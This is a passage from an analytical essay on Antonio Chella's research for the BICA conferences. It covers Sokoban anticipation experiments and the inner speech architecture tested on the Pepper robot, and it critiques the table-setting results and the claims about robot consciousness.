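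The next call, *Second International Conference on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures* (Williams, 2011), listed emotional intelligence and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), but neither consciousness nor the self. "Machine consciousness and BICA" appeared in the 2012 call, when Chella was chair. He may have added it, but if so, he was reviving an earlier topic. The topic had not entirely disappeared in 2011, since that year's proceedings include an abstract on externalism, the view that experience depends on relations between an agent and its surroundings and not on the brain alone.

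The 2014 conference took place at MIT from 7 to 9 November and included a symposium on emotional AI, according to ISPR's *Call* (2014). PhilEvents lists a symposium on robot consciousness at MIT on the same dates. The organisers of that symposium wanted to explore whether anyone could build a conscious robot and to study how consciousness might help a robot plan and control its behaviour.

The 2015 call, LIRIS's *Call for paper*, listed "introspection, metacognitive reasoning and self-awareness" and didn't use the word "consciousness", though that year's conference had a session on the subject. The same phrase appears in the 2026 call and in the BICA Society's *BICA 2021*, which also names Chella as a member of the programme and organising committees. The organisers seem to have reused much of the list from year to year, so the absence of "consciousness" from the 2026 call is unlikely to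 reflect a recent decision. The society also named consciousness among its topics for the 2025 meeting. The word has appeared in some years and not others since 2009, without a clear trend, and the calls are a poor guide to how much the members discussed it.

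## What did Chella's own research contribute?

Chella's best-developed contribution is a design for robots that talk to themselves, which he published in 2019 with Arianna Pipitone, a colleague at Palermo. They later tested a version of it on a robot that helps to set a table. In the decade before the design, he wrote shorter papers for BICA meetings, nearly all with co-authors and several with someone else as first author.

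### Papers for the BICA meetings

Two of these papers date from the 2009 symposium. One, listed in dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2009*, is by Chella, Haris Dindo and Daniele Zambuto and covers "grounded" interaction between people and robots. "Grounded" usually means that a robot's words are linked to what it perceives. The other, by Chella, Massimo Cossentino and Valeria Seidita, was a step toward a method for designing conscious robots.

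Seidita, Cossentino and Chella returned to design methods in *How to Engineer Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, a two-page paper in the Palermo proceedings that Chella and colleagues edited. They argued that engineers can't build a complete intelligence from scratch and should instead start with a minimum of intelligence and let the system develop in its environment, much as Samsonovich and Mueller had proposed in 2008. After comparing several architectures, including Soar, they concluded that existing software engineering lacked the right concepts for designing such systems.

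Their own concept was a triad of agent, goal and environment, written ⟨a, g, e⟩. The agent has a brain and a body, and it pursues its goal in both an external environment of other agents and objects and an internal environment of its own emotions, knowledge and reasoning. They defined the environment as a collection of cognitive systems, each with its own agent, goal and environment, so the same description could cover anything from a simple organism to a society. This definition doesn't account for objects such as a table, which is part of a robot's environment but has no goals. They also don't explain where the nesting stops or give a worked example.

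Chella also worked on robots that show emotion. His co-authors on the 2010 paper about a humanoid robot with emotions and a personality were Rosario Sorbello, Giorgio Vassallo and Giovanni Pilato, according to dblp. In 2012, the four of them and Marcello Giardina presented a new architecture that used an Android mobile device as the robot's interface. dblp's *BICA 2012* page lists five papers by Chella at the Palermo meeting, and the paper on this architecture is the only one with him as first author.

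### Planning ahead in Sokoban

Another of the five, *Simulation and Anticipation as Tools for Coordinating with the Future*, includes an experiment as well as a design. Dindo was the first author, and the five co-authors included Chella and Kristinn Thórisson. They cited the 2011 paper on the BICA Challenge for the view that real intelligence requires predicting the distant effects of one's actions, and proposed a way for an agent to do so.

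Their system uses forward models, which predict what will happen after a command, and inverse models, which propose a command that would achieve a goal. When several inverse models suit the situation, the system simulates the results of following each one. It connects a copy of its decision-making process to simulated sensors, so the copy keeps choosing actions as if it were in the world. A cost function, which the designers write for the task, then selects the best simulated future.

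The system next searches that future for actions worth taking early, such as those that serve a goal it doesn't have yet. It simulates taking the action now, and acts only if the simulation later rejoins the original plan. People do something similar when they buy food before they are hungry.

Dindo and colleagues tested the system on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid to marked positions. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push against a wall can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In one example, to push a box downward, the agent first moves a neighbouring box out of the way, although moving that box isn't one of its current goals.

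For comparison, ten doctoral students who had never played Sokoban each played six games. The system made the same anticipatory decisions as the students in 83% of situations. This is promising, but the researchers don't report how many situations there were or how often a simpler program would have agreed with the students. Beginners also make mistakes, so agreeing with them is better evidence of human-like planning than of good planning.

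### From introspection to inner speech

In *Knowledge acquisition through introspection in Human-Robot Cooperation*, published in the BICA Society's journal, Chella, Lanza and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for a robot that works in a team with people to monitor its own knowledge. When the robot encounters something new, it checks whether it already has a concept for it and, if not, acquires one. The paper links this ability to the "critical mass" that a system needs to keep learning.

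They also wrote that "a kind of self-consciousness emerges" when the robot checks its knowledge. This is a strong description of a modest ability, since a library catalogue also shows when a title is missing. The ability is still useful, because a robot that finds a gap in its knowledge can ask a teammate for help before it makes a mistake.

The same four researchers presented an early version of the inner speech design at an AAAI symposium on conscious AI systems, held at Stanford in March 2019. Their paper was *Inner Speech for a Self-Conscious Robot* by Pipitone, Lanza and colleagues (2019). Chella edited the symposium's papers with Riccardo Manzotti and three others.

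*A Cognitive Architecture for Inner Speech* (Chella and Pipitone, 2019) then set out the design in more detail. It appeared in *Cognitive Systems Research*, the journal that absorbed the society's own. It was probably not a regular conference paper, as it is missing from the Springer proceedings of that year's meeting in Seattle (dblp, *10th BICA 2019*).

### How the inner speech loop works

The design combines two existing models. One is the Standard Model of the Mind, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed in 2017 as a structure common to many cognitive architectures. It includes perception, action, working memory, and separate long-term memories for facts and skills.

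The other is the psychologist Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, particularly its phonological loop, which holds words by silently repeating them. Someone who repeats a telephone number while looking for a pen is using this loop. Its store serves as an inner ear, and its articulatory process as an inner voice. A central executive controls the loop and directs attention.

Chella and Pipitone put the inner ear in the robot's short-term memory and the inner voice among its motor modules, since silent speech is an action. They also divided perception into one part for the outside world and another for the robot itself, including its body, emotions, beliefs and intentions.

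They described the process in event calculus, a logic for stating what is true at a given time. A fact, φ, can be about the world or about the robot. For example, holds(battery(low), t) means that the robot's battery is low at time t. The cycle then has six steps:

1. The robot perceives the fact, which Chella and Pipitone write as P(φ).
2. The perception module reduces the fact to its ordinary words, here {battery, low}, and sends them to the inner ear.
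3. The central executive recalls related information from memory.
4. The phonological loop integrates this information with the original words.
5. The inner voice produces the longer result as a silent sentence.
6. The inner ear parses the sentence as new input, and the cycle starts again.

The last step makes this more than a memory search. A robot with a low battery might recall that its charger is by the door. When that sentence returns as input, it can direct the robot's attention to the door or prompt an intention to go there.

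Reducing facts to words also loses information. "The apple is on the table" and "the table is on the apple" both become {on, apple, table}. The robot can only tell them apart by checking the full fact in memory, so the words work more like search terms than a sentence expressing a thought.

### Pepper and the green box

Chella and Pipitone tried the loop on Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics. A red, a yellow and a green box were on a table in front of it, and a user asked where the green box was. The researchers had already given Pepper the positions of the boxes as a set of beliefs and listed by hand the words that can answer a "where" question.

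Pepper's speech recognition reduced the question to {where, green, box}. On the first pass through the loop, Pepper matched "where" to the hand-made list and retrieved "on", "left", "right", "up" and "down". The inner voice fed these words, along with "green" and "box", back to the inner ear. On the second pass, "on" and "right" matched two of the stored beliefs. Pepper found nothing new after that, so the loop stopped and the robot answered aloud that the green box was on the yellow one and to the right of the red one.

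The answer was correct, but the description of how Pepper reached it is incomplete. Chella and Pipitone write that recall returns anything that matches one of the current words. Every belief about the boxes contains the word "box", so this rule would return all of them. To get only the two relevant beliefs, Pepper needs a stricter rule, such as requiring both "green" and a word for a position.

An ordinary database search for the green box's position would have given the same answer in one step. Chella and Pipitone tried only this one scenario, and they didn't run Pepper without the loop for comparison. They expected the method to work with other objects once someone had added the facts about them, which is reasonable, but adding the facts is a large part of the work. The demonstration shows that the loop runs, but not whether talking to itself helps a robot.

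In earlier simulations, Robert Clowes and colleagues studied a neural network whose outputs were words for possible actions. The network chose actions more accurately when it received those words back as inputs. Chella and Pipitone pointed out that nobody had explained why this helped, and they hoped to find out by formalising each step.

### From boxes to self-awareness

Alain Morin and Famira Racy, two psychologists at Mount Royal University in Calgary, joined the project for the next paper, *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020). The team distinguished awareness as experience from self-awareness, which they defined as monitoring oneself. They aimed to give robots a simple form of self-awareness.

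In their main example, Pepper looks at a table with fruit and cutlery. It recognises an apple and produces "apple is a fruit". When this sentence returns as input, it leads to "orange is a fruit", and the robot searches the table for an orange. After finding one, it produces "knife", because a small neural network trained on lists of objects has learned that fruit and cutlery often appear together. By contrast, the designers wrote the rule that leads from one fruit to another. This example is a better case for the loop than the green box, since each sentence gives the robot something new to look for.

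The robot can also describe itself. If it sees an arm move and its motor sensors show that the arm is its own, it produces "my arm is moving" instead of "arm is moving". Chella and colleagues called this a simple form of self-awareness. The label fits their definition, but the robot identifies the arm as its own through its sensors and would have the same information without putting it into words.

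Chella and colleagues also expected that people would trust a robot more if they could hear its inner speech, because they could follow what it was doing. They left measuring trust for later work. The prediction connects their research to the 2011 version of the BICA Challenge, which also depends on people's trust.

### Setting the table

Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *What robots want?*, made the comparison that the green box demonstration lacked. They rebuilt the inner speech model in ACT-R and connected it to Pepper's control software. Pepper then helped one person set a table for an informal lunch, with plastic cutlery glued to sponges so that the robot could grip it.

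The experiment had 60 trials, 30 with inner speech and 30 without. The researchers created a conflict in 20 trials of each kind. The person asked for something that broke the rules of etiquette or for an object already on the table, or part of the robot, Pepper, wasn't working properly. Pepper spoke its inner speech aloud. After each trial, the person also judged whether the robot's decision process was transparent.

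| | With inner speech | Without inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Trials judged transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Mean time to resolve a conflict | 47 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Mean time from request to start of action | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |

Pepper did better on success and transparency when it talked to itself (inner speech), but it was much slower. Inner speech helped very little with a simple request. When the person asked for a napkin, the robot succeeded and the person found it transparent in both conditions, but inner speech increased the time it took to start from 5 seconds to 29.

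The benefit came from how Pepper handled conflicts between instructions and etiquette. In one trial, the person told Pepper to put the napkin on the fork, although etiquette required it to go on the plate. With inner speech, Pepper noted the problem, asked whether the person really wanted this, and went ahead when the person said yes. Without inner speech, the robot either did nothing or broke the rule without asking. Pipitone and Chella counted both outcomes as failures, so putting the napkin on the fork could count as a success only with inner speech.

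Scoring the trials this way may be reasonable, because the person had confirmed the request in the first case. But it suggests that the useful part was asking the person a question, which the robot without inner speech could not do. A fairer comparison would include a third robot that asks the same questions but never feeds its own sentences back. If it did as well as the robot with inner speech, this feedback would have added nothing to the success rate.

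The transparency result has a similar problem, since a robot that explains itself aloud is naturally easier to follow than one that doesn't. This is still a practical advantage. Pipitone and Chella compared inner speech to a log of the robot's decisions that people without technical knowledge can understand. But a robot could give such explanations without using them as input. The experiment also had only one participant, who could hear which condition was running, so it can't show how other people would judge the robot.

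Pipitone and Chella acknowledged several limits of the system itself. Pepper could only handle requests made up of a verb, an object and a location. It used speech recognition but no vision, and the researchers told it what was on the table at the start of each trial. It also couldn't learn new concepts, because the designers had fixed its knowledge in advance.

Language models have since made some of these limits much easier to overcome. They can compose sentences on almost any subject, and many write out intermediate steps and use them as input for the next step, much like the loop that Chella and Pipitone designed. But they also make it harder to rely on what a robot says about itself, because a language model can give a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it reached a decision. In the 2021 system, the rules that produced Pepper's sentences also led to its actions, so the sentences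 were a fairly good guide to its decisions.

### Does inner speech bring experience?

A robot could have inner speech without having any experience. Pepper produces "my arm is moving" because its sensors and rules lead to that sentence, and this process doesn't require the robot to feel its arm move. Haikonen would have denied that Pepper's inner speech could make it conscious at all, because that speech is a program and he held that no program could be conscious.

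In the 2020 paper, Chella and colleagues cite Morin's finding that people who lose their inner speech after a brain injury also lose some of their self-awareness. This is a good reason to think that inner speech helps people reflect on themselves. But people have experience before they reflect on it, so the finding doesn't show that adding inner speech to a machine would create experience.

Chella himself has made a related objection. He and Manzotti criticised explanations of consciousness that place an intermediate level between the physical world and experience. Inner speech could become such a level if someone proposed that a robot's circuits produce inner speech, which then produces experience. Engineers can explain how circuits produce inner speech, and Pepper is a working example, but explaining how inner speech produces experience is as hard as explaining how circuits could produce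 it.

This criticism does not undermine inner speech as a model of self-monitoring, which was the stated aim in 2020. It is a bigger problem for the 2019 paper, where Chella and Pipitone wrote that a conscious thought emerges from a single round of the loop. If "conscious" there includes experience, their claim implies that Pepper had conscious thoughts about the green box, and the only evidence for them is that Pepper matched some words.
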